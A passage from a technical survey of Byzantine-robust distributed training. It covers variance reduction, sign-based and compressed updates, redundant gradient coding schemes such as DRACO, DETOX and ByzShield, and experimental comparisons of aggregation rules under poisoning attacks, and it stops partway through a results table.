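dᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ(θₜ) + β · (dᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − gᵢ,ₜ(θₜ₋₁)),

where it computes both gradients on the same samples. Their difference estimates how much the gradient changed during the last step, and the worker uses it to bring the old average up to date. It stores only its previous message and the previous model, but computes two gradients per sample.

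With any rule that meets the (δmax, c) criterion, the average of E‖∇Q‖² over T rounds is of order

(σ · √(cδ + 1/n) / T)^(2/3),

leaving out L and the initial loss. The error goes to zero with i.i.d. data even if the workers hold separate samples, because the theorem assumes fresh samples in every round. To make the squared gradient norm 100 times smaller, MVR needs about 1,000 times as many rounds, and ordinary momentum about 10,000 times as many.

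The faster rate requires bounded variance and also requires the gradient of each batch, not just the average gradient, to change smoothly with θ. To simplify the calculation, the proof assumes a first batch of T samples, which roughly doubles the total number of samples. Karimireddy and colleagues say that varying the learning rate and momentum would avoid this. Their experiments use only ordinary momentum, so they do not test MVR.

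### Byz-VR-MARINA and occasional full gradients

Byrd-SAGA converges slowly in theory partly because SAGA's analysis relies on unbiased gradients, while robust rules are generally biased. Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, chose an estimator that tolerates this bias better. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, works as follows:

1. The server broadcasts its last aggregated vector R and the result of a random draw. Every worker takes the step −γR.
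2. With a small probability p, all honest workers compute and send their exact gradients over all N samples.
3. Otherwise, each honest worker picks b samples, computes the change in their average gradient between the old and new models, and sends R plus this change.
4. The server aggregates the received vectors to get the next R.

In most rounds, the honest vectors start from the same R and differ only in the estimated change. As training slows down, shorter steps produce smaller changes, so the honest vectors move closer together. Workers can also compress these changes, which the next section covers.

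A common choice is p = b/N. With 1,000 samples per worker and b = 10, a full pass happens about once every 100 rounds, and each worker computes about 30 gradients per round on average. Workers do not need to store a table of gradients, but all honest workers must make the full pass in the same round, so the slowest one can delay the rest.

For smooth non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient norm falls in proportion to 1/T until it reaches a permanent term of 24cδG²/p. Their proof does not assume a variance bound that holds at every θ. If all workers hold the same data, G is zero and so is the permanent term. This does not contradict the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods, because that bound assumes noise remains in every honest gradient, and exact gradients over a finite dataset have none.

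With separate i.i.d. samples, the published guarantee is disappointing. G² is about σ²/N, so with p = b/N the permanent term becomes 24cδσ²/b. This is no better than aggregating ordinary stochastic gradients from batches of b. But the factor 1/p comes from the proof, which treats both kinds of round together. Treating them separately removes it:

1. In a full-gradient round, the server's expected squared error is at most 4cδG², whatever the previous error was.
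2. In other rounds, the previous error carries over, multiplied by at most 1 + p/2. The rest of the new error is proportional to the squared length of the last step, which a small enough learning rate controls.
3. Full-gradient rounds replace the old error often enough to keep the total bounded, and the permanent term becomes at most 8cδG².

With separate i.i.d. samples, this is about 8cδσ²/N, so the method keeps most of the benefit of a full pass.

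Gorbunov and colleagues also compare the number of rounds needed to reach ‖∇Q‖ ≤ ε when all workers have the same data, leaving out constants, L and the initial loss.

| Method | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Worker momentum | 1/ε² + σ²(cδ + 1/n)/(bε⁴) |
| MVR | 1/ε² + σ√(cδ + 1/n)/(√b · ε³) |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | [1 + √(cδN²/b³ + N/(b²n))]/ε² |

Byz-VR-MARINA outperforms momentum and MVR when ε is small. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, 1,000 samples per worker, batches of 32 and the trimmed mean, it outperforms momentum when ε is below about 5% of σ, and MVR when ε is below about 4% of σ. It may offer no advantage to a user who needs only a rough solution.

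The experiments used logistic regression, mainly on the a9a dataset. In the main test, four honest workers and one Byzantine worker each had access to all the data, and the server used the coordinate-wise median with buckets of two. Byz-VR-MARINA was the only method whose error kept shrinking geometrically. However, the attacks were weak. With one attacker among five workers, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of only about 0.25 standard deviations, or zero with Karimireddy and colleagues' correction.

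A second test divided the shuffled data among 15 honest workers and added five Byzantine ones. No method was best under every attack. Byz-VR-MARINA did particularly well with no attack and under the A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation attacks, while ordinary momentum was best when attackers flipped labels or the signs of their updates.

### Doubts about deep networks

Subtracting an old gradient can also add noise. If a sample's current and stored gradients have equal variance and correlation r, the corrected gradient has 2(1 − r) times the original variance, so the correction reduces variance only if r is above one half. In SAGA, a stored gradient is on average about N rounds old, and a deep network can change a lot in that time. MVR and Byz-VR-MARINA use the previous round's model as the reference, so the correlation should be higher, but errors in the estimated changes can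 build up.

Image training also often crops or flips each picture at random, so SAGA's stored gradient may come from a different version of the picture. The other two methods can use the same version for both gradients, but a full pass requires a fixed set of N samples, which random changes don't provide. Many networks also use units whose slope jumps at zero, which violates the smoothness assumptions.

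The experiments described here do not settle these doubts, because none tested variance reduction on a model larger than the small MNIST network. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) extends the tests to CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. It proposes Byz-DM21, which uses double momentum, and Byz-VR-DM21, which adds variance reduction, and analyses both for general non-convex losses.

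## Sign-based and compressed updates

Sending gradients is often the slowest part of distributed training. For the image classifier used as an example so far, a full-precision gradient is about 6.7 megabytes, and every worker sends one in every round. Workers can shorten their messages by rounding values or leaving some out. Sending only one bit per coordinate also limits each worker's influence, but most other kinds of compression add noise that makes attacks harder to detect.

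### Majority vote

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, reduce each value to its sign:

1. Each worker computes a stochastic gradient and sends the sign of every coordinate.
2. The server counts the signs in each coordinate and broadcasts the majority sign.
3. Each worker moves every parameter by the learning rate γ, against the majority sign.

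Sending one-bit signs instead of 32-bit numbers cuts communication between workers and the server by a factor of 32 in both directions. In a variant called Signum, workers send the signs of their momentum.

A Byzantine worker has one vote per coordinate, however large a gradient it reports. In the seven-number example, all five honest values are positive, so the vote is at worst five to two and the model moves in the right direction. If n is odd and no value is zero, the majority sign is the sign of the coordinate-wise median.

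The vote is less reliable when honest workers disagree. Suppose nine workers vote on one coordinate, and each honest worker independently gets the sign right 80% of the time. Three attackers among them may either flip the signs they compute, which makes each of them right 20% of the time, or know the correct sign and always vote against it. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Honest workers right | No attack | Three flip their own signs | Three know the correct sign |
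|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.0% | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| 60% | 73.3% | 58.3% | 23.3% |

With three flippers, the vote is slightly less reliable than a single honest worker. In both rows it is still more likely to be right than wrong, but attackers who know the correct sign can reverse the result when honest workers' signs are noisy.

### A guarantee against blind attackers

Bernstein and colleagues' theorem covers attackers who multiply each coordinate of their own gradient by any number, provided they choose the numbers before seeing that gradient. These attackers can flip signs, randomise them or rescale the gradient. The theorem does not cover better-informed attackers who respond to what honest workers send.

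The theorem also assumes that all workers estimate the same gradient, and that the noise in each coordinate is symmetric with a single peak. Let S be the sum of the d coordinates' standard deviations, and let Λ be the sum of the limits on how fast the gradient changes in each coordinate. With T rounds, batches of T samples and δ < ½, the average over the rounds of E‖∇Q‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute coordinates, is at most

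(2/√T) · [ S/((1 − 2δ)√n) + √(Λ(Q(θ₀) − Q*)) ].

When a third of the workers are attackers, the noise term triples, as if the server had only a ninth as many workers. The batches are also large, since a run of 1,000 rounds requires a million gradients per worker.

If the noise is symmetric and single-peaked, an honest worker reports the correct sign more than half the time, however small the gradient is. This is enough for a majority vote to withstand attackers who flip the signs they compute, as long as honest workers outnumber them. Attackers who know the true sign and always vote against it are harder to beat. If they make up a third of a large group, honest workers must be right more than 75% of the time. With normally distributed noise, a coordinate's gradient must then be at least 0.67 times the standard deviation of its noise. Larger batches lower this threshold by reducing the noise,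 but any fixed batch size leaves small gradients unprotected.

Gradients are often small relative to their noise in practice. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, every coordinate's gradient was below 1.15 times its noise by about the 40th pass through the data.

### Experiments with majority vote

Bernstein and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet using 7 to 15 cloud machines. Majority vote finished 80 passes over the training data about 25% sooner than ordinary distributed SGD, with slightly lower test accuracy. Communication was often about four times faster, well below the theoretical 32 times.

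In the robustness test, some of the seven machines inverted the signs they sent. The network still learned with three attackers (43%), although training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. They also compared majority vote with Multi-Krum (f = 2) on CIFAR-10, using seven workers. Multi-Krum failed completely with three or more attackers, which its guarantee does not cover, while majority vote deteriorated gradually.

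All these attackers were blind. Zhu and Ling (2021), in *BROADCAST*, report that signSGD failed under several common Byzantine attacks.

### When honest signs mislead

Because majority vote follows the sign of the median, it shares the median's bias on skewed noise. In Bernstein and colleagues' example, a gradient is 50 with probability 10% and −1 otherwise. The mean is 4.1, but 90% of honest workers vote negative. With nine honest workers, the majority is wrong in 99.9% of rounds, and adding workers increases the error rate.

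As with the median, larger batches help unless the skew comes from differences between clients' data. If each worker averages seven samples, one value of 50 outweighs six values of −1, so the average is positive 52% of the time. The majority vote of a large enough group of workers is then usually correct.

### Error feedback

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) corrects the bias by having each worker store its compression error and add it to the next gradient. The worker sends the signs of this sum and a single magnitude shared by all entries, then stores the difference between the sum and the message as the new error.

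Suppose the gradient is always (4, 1), and the size is the average absolute value of the two coordinates:

| Round | Gradient plus stored error | Message | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| 2 | (5.5, −0.5) | (3, −3) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 3 | (6.5, 3.5) | (5, 5) | (1.5, −1.5) |

The messages in rounds 2 and 3 add up to (8, 2), which equals the sum of two gradients, and the pattern then repeats. Plain signSGD would move both parameters by the same amount in every round. The 2019 paper proves that error feedback makes signSGD converge without attackers, and gives a simple convex problem on which plain signSGD cannot converge even with exact gradients.

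But error feedback removes the limit on each worker's influence. A Byzantine worker can now report an enormous magnitude for its update, so the server needs a robust rule again. Error feedback also makes honest messages harder to compare. Two workers with the same gradient but different stored errors might send (3, −3) and (5, 5), and the distance between these messages is twice the length of the gradient.

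*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) keeps majority vote and applies error feedback only at the server, which stores the error from compressing the combined votes. Attackers still gain nothing by rescaling their gradients. However, when the combined vote is wrong, the stored error can carry the mistake into later rounds. The version with error feedback did not always perform better in the paper's experiments.

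### RSA: a model on every worker

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, also use signs to limit influence, but they compare models instead of gradients. Each worker i keeps its own model θᵢ, and the server keeps θ₀. Honest workers and the server try to minimise

Σ [Qᵢ(θᵢ) + λ‖θᵢ − θ₀‖₁] + Q₀(θ₀),

where the sum covers the honest workers, Q₀ is a regularisation term, and λ sets the penalty for disagreeing with the server. The updates are:

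- Worker i: θᵢ ← θᵢ − γ · [gᵢ + λ · sign(θᵢ − θ₀)].
- Server: θ₀ ← θ₀ − γ · [∇Q₀(θ₀) + λ · Σ sign(θ₀ − θᵢ)], summing over all n workers.

The workers send whole models, but the server uses only the signs of the differences between their models and its own. Any one worker can therefore move a coordinate of the server's model by at most γλ per round.

The method does not need i.i.d. data because each worker's model can settle at a different point. The honest models all agree at the best shared model θ* if λ is at least the largest absolute coordinate of any honest worker's gradient at θ*. This threshold is higher when clients' data differ, because their gradients at θ* then cancel in the sum without each being close to zero. A larger λ also gives attackers more influence, so differences between clients still make the method less robust. Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below the threshold.

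For strongly convex losses and a learning rate that eventually falls as a/t, where t is the round, they prove that the expected squared distance from θ* approaches at most

a · λ²f²d/ε.

Here ε is a positive constant limited by the curvature of Q₀. The factor λ²f²d arises because f attackers can together push each of d coordinates with force λf. The bound is zero without attackers but is otherwise too loose to be useful. For one of the paper's MNIST tests, with f = 8 and λ = 0.07, even the best allowed constants give a bound of about 10⁸.

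RSA did much better in experiments. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 20 workers and gave each digit to two of them. Byzantine workers copied the message of one honest worker. With eight attackers, four digits were missing from the honest workers' data, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that accuracy, while Krum and both medians failed.

These results depended on tuning λ, which the researchers set to 0.5 in this test but to 0.07 or 0.01 in other attack tests. A real server would have to choose λ without knowing the attack. With i.i.d. data, RSA performed about as well as the geometric median but ran faster.

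### How compression noise helps attackers

Other compression methods keep some information about coordinate magnitudes. Random sparsification sends k randomly chosen coordinates out of d, multiplies them by d/k, and treats the rest as zero. Quantisation rounds each value randomly to one of a few levels. For example, if the levels are 0 and 1, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Both methods are unbiased, meaning the expected message equals the original vector.

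The noise can be large, though. For random sparsification,

E‖C(g) − g‖² = (d/k − 1) · ‖g‖²,

where C(g) is the compressed gradient. If workers keep 10% of the coordinates, the typical error is three times as long as the gradient itself, even when the gradient is exact.

Averaging removes much of the noise from compression when all workers are honest. Zhu and Ling prove that in that case compression requires a smaller learning rate but does not increase the bound on the final error. Robust rules are more sensitive to this noise because they depend on how closely the workers' vectors agree. If 25 workers each keep a different random 10% of the coordinates, only two or three of them report any given coordinate. The coordinate-wise median is then almost always zero, so the model stops updating even without an attacker.

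### Compressing differences instead of gradients

The noise is proportional to the length of the compressed vector, so workers can reduce it by compressing something shorter. Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, do this in Byz-EF21:

1. Each worker computes its exact gradient and subtracts a stored vector hᵢ.
2. It sends a compressed version of the difference, such as the k largest coordinates, and adds this message to hᵢ.
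3. The server adds the message to its own copy of hᵢ, then applies a robust rule to all n stored vectors.

If a worker can send only one coordinate per round, its gradient stays at (4, 1) and hᵢ starts at zero, it sends the 4 first and then the 1, after which hᵢ is exact. Without hᵢ, it would send the 4 every round and never send the 1. As training settles, gradients change less, so the differences shrink and the compression noise disappears.

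This is a newer form of error feedback, called EF21. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* notes that bounds for the older form typically depend on differences between workers' data or require bounded gradients, and that EF21 addresses these problems. Berg Thomsen, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2026), in *A Tight Theory of Error Feedback Algorithms in Distributed Optimization*, derive tight convergence rates for both forms, but without Byzantine workers.

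Rammal and colleagues call their methods the first provably Byzantine-robust ones with error feedback. Zhu and Ling had described an earlier method that combines error feedback with discarding the messages with the largest norms, although it needs an estimate of the Byzantine fraction and assumes bounded gradients.

Byz-EF21 has a weaker guarantee when workers' data differ. Its permanent error is of order (cδ + √(cδ)) · G², where c is the constant in the (δmax, c) criterion. When few workers are Byzantine, √(cδ) is much larger than cδ. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) adds momentum to EF21 so that workers can use stochastic gradients without large batches, and claims a permanent error that matches the lower bound.

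Rammal and colleagues' other main method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, uses unbiased compression. Unlike Byz-VR-MARINA, which compresses gradient changes but sometimes sends full gradients, it compresses every message. With ω = d/k − 1, it reaches ‖∇Q‖ ≤ ε in about

[1 + (ω + √N/b) · (1/√(n − f) + √(cδ))]/ε²

rounds, leaving out constants. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, 1,000 samples per worker, batches of 32 and the trimmed mean, keeping 10% of the coordinates gives about 6/ε² rounds, compared with 30/ε² for Byz-VR-MARINA. Without compression, Byz-DASHA-PAGE would need about 1.5/ε². Compression thus makes training take four times as many rounds, but each message contains a tenth as many values, so workers send about 60% fewer values in total. Sending the positions of the chosen coordinates uses up part of this saving.

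### Sending the same coordinates

Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, avoid mismatched coordinates more directly. In their method, RoSDHB, the server picks k random coordinates in each round and every worker sends its values for those coordinates. The workers don't need to send positions, and a shared random seed can replace the server's list of coordinates. The server keeps a momentum vector for each worker and applies a robust rule to these vectors. Each worker stores two vectors of length d, compared with four in Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

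With exact gradients, a rule with robustness coefficient κ, and κB² ≤ 1/7, the expected squared gradient norm after T rounds is of order

[ (d/k)/T + κG² ]/(1 − κB²),

where B, as before, measures how the dissimilarity grows with the gradient. Compression doesn't affect the permanent error. However, a tenfold reduction in message size requires ten times as many rounds in this bound, so the theory promises no saving in the total number of values sent.

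The experiments were more encouraging. Gupta and colleagues used ten honest workers, with one or three attackers in the main tests. They tested the trimmed mean against the Fall of Empires attack. On MNIST, with at most 10% of the coordinates sent, RoSDHB exceeded 92.5% accuracy, compared with about 88.5% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On CIFAR-10, it exceeded 70%, compared with about 44%. With 30% of the coordinates sent per round, RoSDHB sent 89% fewer values than Byz-DASHA-PAGE to reach the same MNIST accuracy.

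These tests were far from the theorem's conditions. When workers send 10% of the coordinates, the theorem requires momentum that averages over roughly 19,000 rounds, but the MNIST runs lasted 250. The CIFAR-10 runs also used stochastic gradients, which the proof does not cover.

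## Redundant computation and gradient coding

With a robust rule, the server must guess which vectors are honest because each worker computes a different gradient. If the server gives several workers the same samples, their correct gradients are identical, and any difference proves that at least one is wrong. With enough copies, the server can discard the wrong gradients and recover exactly the gradient it would have received without Byzantine workers. This requires no assumption about the noise, so any convergence proof for ordinary training still holds. The error floors in the earlier sections do not apply, because their proofs rely on attackers inventing data or noise that the server cannot check.

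These methods require extra computation. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents two schemes that recover the exact sum of the gradients and proves that no scheme of this kind can use fewer copies of the gradients.

### Voting on repeated gradients

DRACO's simpler scheme is a repetition code, in which each gradient has r = 2f + 1 copies:

1. The server splits the round's samples into n batches and the workers into n/r groups of r workers. Each group receives r batches.
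2. Every worker in a group computes the gradients of all the group's batches and sends their sum.
3. The server takes the majority answer in each group. At most f of the 2f + 1 answers are Byzantine, so the honest answer always wins.
4. The server adds the winning answers.

Suppose six workers train a one-parameter model with f = 1 and r = 3. The six batch gradients are 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.1. Workers 1 to 3 each compute the first three gradients and should send their sum, 2.8, while workers 4 to 6 each compute the other three and should send 3.8. If worker 2 sends 2.9 instead, the first group's majority vote is still 2.8, and the server recovers the correct mean, (2.8 + 3.8)/6 = 1.1. A robust aggregation rule could hardly detect an error of 0.1, but the vote removes a single worker's error whatever its size.

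A second attacker in the same group could break the scheme. If workers 1 and 2 both send 10, they win their group's vote and the server's result rises to 2.3. Two attackers in different groups have no effect as long as each group's two honest workers agree.

### Why exact recovery needs 2f + 1 copies

Suppose only 2f workers compute the gradient of some batch.

1. Split these workers into two sets, A and B, of f workers each.
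2. In the first case, the batch's true gradient is u and set A is Byzantine. Its members send what they would have sent if the gradient were v.
3. In the second case, the true gradient is v and set B is Byzantine. Its members send what they would have sent if the gradient were u.
4. The server receives the same messages in both cases, because the other workers' messages do not depend on this batch. But the correct sums differ by u − v, so the server must be wrong in at least one case.

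The argument holds regardless of how the workers encode their gradients and how the server decodes them. With 25 workers and f = 5, each worker must do 11 times as much computation. With f = 12, every worker must process every batch, and adding workers no longer saves computing time.

DRACO takes its assignments from gradient coding, a technique for recovering the full gradient when some workers answer too slowly. According to *Communication-Efficient Approximate Gradient Coding* (2026), exact recovery despite f missing answers requires only f + 1 copies when the assignment is regular. DRACO needs f more copies because the server can detect which answers are missing but not which are false.

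### The cyclic code

The repetition code requires n to be a multiple of 2f + 1. DRACO's cyclic code does not. It arranges the n batches in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. With six workers and f = 1, worker 1 takes batches 1, 2 and 3, worker 2 takes batches 2, 3 and 4, and so on round to worker 6, who takes batches 6, 1 and 2. The method then works as follows:

1. Each worker sends a weighted sum of its gradients. The weights ensure that, if everyone is honest, 2f particular combinations of the n messages equal zero.
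2. The server computes these combinations. Anything left over comes from Byzantine errors, and since at most f messages contain errors, a small system of equations identifies the senders.
3. The server drops their messages and combines the rest into the sum of all n gradients.

To reduce the computation in the second step, the server first replaces each message with a single number, a randomly weighted sum of its coordinates. In exact arithmetic, the probability that an error disappears in this sum is zero.

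### Costs and reported speed

With either code, each worker computes 2f + 1 times as many gradients but still sends one vector. When the model is large, decoding takes on the order of nd operations, the same as averaging.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared DRACO with training based on the geometric median, using 45 workers and one, three or five attackers. The attackers sent either −100 times their true gradient or a vector with −100 in every coordinate. The table shows the seconds per round for a 152-layer network when five attackers sent the constant vector.

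| Method | Gradients | Communication | Encoding | Server's aggregation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75.0 |

On CIFAR-10 under the reversed-gradient attack, the repetition code reached a given accuracy 2.6 to 5.5 times faster than the geometric median, which never reached 90%. On a small dataset of film reviews, the repetition code was up to 19 times faster.

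These speedups depend on a very slow baseline. The geometric median took 212 seconds, enough time for about 2,400 plain averages, yet Pillutla and colleagues needed only three to five Weiszfeld iterations. If the server had aggregated in less than about 27 seconds, rounds with the geometric median would have been faster than DRACO's. Damaskinos and colleagues' test without an attack also favoured robust aggregation. Both Multi-Krum and DRACO eventually matched ordinary TensorFlow's accuracy in that test, but DRACO took longer, according to the course slides *Byzantine-Resilient Model Training* by Chen, Giaretta and Perez-Ramirez.

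### DETOX: small groups, then a robust rule

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) reduces the number of copies by letting attackers win a few votes. The server assigns workers to small groups at random and takes a majority vote in each. It then usually averages the winning gradients in larger groups and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the results.

With 45 workers, of which f = 5 are Byzantine, and three copies of each computation, there are 15 groups, and the attackers need two workers in a group to win its vote. If workers are assigned to groups at random, the attackers win an average of 0.43 of the 15 votes, so the Byzantine fraction falls from 11% of workers to 3% of votes. But the groups stay fixed, so the attackers have about a 40% chance of controlling at least one group throughout training.

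The server no longer recovers the exact gradient. With high probability, its error is close to that of averaging all the round's samples without attackers, almost regardless of the Byzantine fraction. The proof requires at least 3 + 2 log₂ f copies and at most one Byzantine worker in 80. For f = 5, this means nine copies, compared with DRACO's 11, and at least 400 workers. For f = 100, 17 copies are enough, compared with DRACO's 201.

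The experiments used only three copies and 45 workers, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The next table shows test accuracy with five attackers using the A Little Is Enough attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

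Part of this gain may come from larger batches rather than voting. Each DETOX worker averaged 96 samples, compared with 32 for the plain rules, and in Yang and colleagues' tests, increasing the batch size alone helped greatly against this attack. A fairer test would have given every method the same computation per worker.

DETOX also leaves the server fewer vectors to compare. Under a reversed-gradient attack, median aggregation reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times faster with DETOX than without it.

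### ByzShield: spreading the copies

Random groups offer little protection against an attacker who knows the groups and can choose which workers to corrupt. In the DETOX example, he can corrupt two workers in each of two groups and win 13% of the votes, more than the 11% of vectors he would control without redundancy. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *ByzShield*, design assignments for this kind of attacker.

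One design assigns 25 batches to 15 workers by arranging the batches in a five-by-five grid. A Latin square fills the grid with five symbols, each appearing once in every row and column. Each symbol stands for a worker, which receives the five batches marked with it. The design uses three Latin squares, each with its own five workers, so every batch goes to three workers. Workers from the same square share no batches, and the squares are chosen so that any two workers from different squares share exactly one.

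Attackers can win a vote only if at least two of them share the batch. Any pair shares at most one batch, so f attackers can win at most f(f − 1)/2 of the 25 votes. The table gives the largest share of the server's inputs that attackers can corrupt.

| Byzantine workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
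| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% |

ByzShield always does better than separate groups, but with six or more attackers it does worse than no redundancy. Because some votes may be false, the server takes their coordinate-wise median, so recovery is again only approximate.

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested ByzShield by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, computing each gradient on five of them and always choosing the most damaging set of attackers. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, ByzShield's accuracy was about 20% higher on average than that of the plain median or DETOX. When nine attackers reversed their gradients, they won 60% of DETOX's majority votes, and its accuracy stayed at 10%. They won 36% of ByzShield's votes, and it still trained fairly well, though Multi-Krum did better. ByzShield was also slow, partly because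 each worker sent five vectors per round. With three attackers using A Little Is Enough, training took 10.8 hours, compared with 4 for DETOX and 3.1 for the plain median.

### Adding copies only after a disagreement

Detecting an error takes fewer copies of a computation than correcting it. With f + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so attackers cannot make a false answer unanimous. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) start with f + 1 copies and request another f only when the first ones disagree. The majority of the 2f + 1 answers is then correct, and the server removes the workers that sent wrong answers.

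Their example with three workers and f = 1 shows how encoding can keep messages short. Each worker computes two of the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃ but sends one vector:

- Worker 1 sends c₁ = g₁ + 2g₂.
- Worker 2 sends c₂ = g₃ − g₂.
- Worker 3 sends c₃ = −g₁ − 2g₃.

The server can compute the total from any two messages, since c₁ + c₂, −(c₂ + c₃) and (c₁ − c₃)/2 all equal g₁ + g₂ + g₃. If the gradients are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, the total is 3.0 and worker 3 should send −3.3. If it sends −3.0 instead, the three calculations give 3.0, 2.7 and 2.85. The mismatch shows that a worker sent a wrong value, but not which one, so the server requests the extra copies.

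Each disagreement exposes at least one attacker, so the extra work happens in at most f rounds. For f = 5, each gradient usually needs six copies instead of DRACO's 11. This saving depends on the same workers staying Byzantine, whereas DRACO also works if the attackers change every round.

A version that uses less computation normally has each gradient computed once and checks each round with probability p. It decides whether to check only after the workers have returned their gradients. On average, at least 1 − 2fp/(2f + 1) of the computed gradients contribute to the update. With f = 5 and p = 10%, this lower bound is 91%, compared with 9% for DRACO. At the same p, a worker that sends a false gradient in every round has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection for 44 rounds.

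However, the server averages false gradients for an expected nine rounds before the first check. Gupta and Vaidya argue that this does no lasting harm because SGD converges from any starting point. That is reasonable for a convex loss, but a single very large gradient could move a deep network's parameters to a region from which training never recovers. Limiting the norm of every gradient would reduce this risk.

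The server can also settle disagreements by computing a few gradients itself. The scheme in *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) needs only f + 1 copies, plus at most f gradient computations at the server and some extra rounds of short messages. This does not contradict the 2f + 1 bound, which assumes that the server computes no gradients and requests no further information.

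### The same data and the same answer

All these methods require several workers to process the same samples. This is easy in a data centre, but federated learning is meant to keep each worker's data local. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that DETOX needs a server that owns the data. Redundancy also cannot detect poisoned samples, because honest workers all compute the same gradient from them.

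Honest workers must also make the same random choices, such as how to crop an image. Even then, their answers can differ, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition and parallel processors may add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Small rounding differences can grow during training. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run differed by 2.9% in accuracy between platforms.

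Rounding differences between honest workers can make a vote that requires exact equality fail even without an attacker. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure that honest workers returned identical gradients, and suggested grouping nearly equal answers where this is impossible. The vote can also be replaced by the coordinate-wise median within each group of workers. If most of the group is honest, attackers can then exploit only the rounding differences. Schemes that check for disagreements still need a threshold for what counts as one.

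Recent work on verified training addresses the rounding problem. *Verde* (2025) uses refereed delegation, in which several parties run the same program and a referee resolves any disagreement. Its library fixes the order of floating-point operations so that different machines produce identical bits, with a training overhead of 1.6 times for a language model of about a billion parameters. An earlier method, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), computes in higher precision and records rounding decisions for others to follow. Its overhead was 1.2 to 1.4 times on GPT-2, but *Verde* objects that the method is secure only if errors stay within the extra digits, which is not guaranteed.

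*TAO* (2025) accepts small differences between machines' results. It sets an error limit for each type of operation, based on theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors, and traces any dispute to a single operation. This avoids the overhead of making every machine produce identical bits, but a dishonest worker can still bias its answer within the limit. In training, these biases could build up over many rounds.

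## What experiments show, and how to run a fair comparison

Most aggregation rules do well in the paper that introduces them, where their designers choose the data, attacks and settings. In wider comparisons, no rule performs best under every attack, and the plain average often beats robust rules under attacks designed to defeat those rules.

### Eight rules under the same attacks

In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) tested eight rules with 20 clients, five of them Byzantine. They trained a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10. The clients received either a random share of the data or a very uneven one that lacked some classes. In one version of each test, clients sent a single gradient per round for 6,000 rounds. In the other, they used federated averaging with 50 local steps per round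 for 600 rounds.

The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy for six of the rules and the plain average when clients hold random shares of the data and train with federated averaging. In the two columns for inner product manipulation (IPM), attackers send −0.5 or −100 times the honest average.

| Rule | No attack | IPM, −0.5 | IPM, −100 | Sign flipping | Label flipping | A Little Is Enough | Noise | Lowest under attack |
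|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80.2% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 78.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 54.5% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% | 71.9% | 54.5% |
| Geometric median | 72.9% | 49.8% | 69.8% | 10.0% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7% | 66.4% | 65.0% | 73.9% | 77.9% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 65.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8% | 73.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 73.1% | 61.1% |
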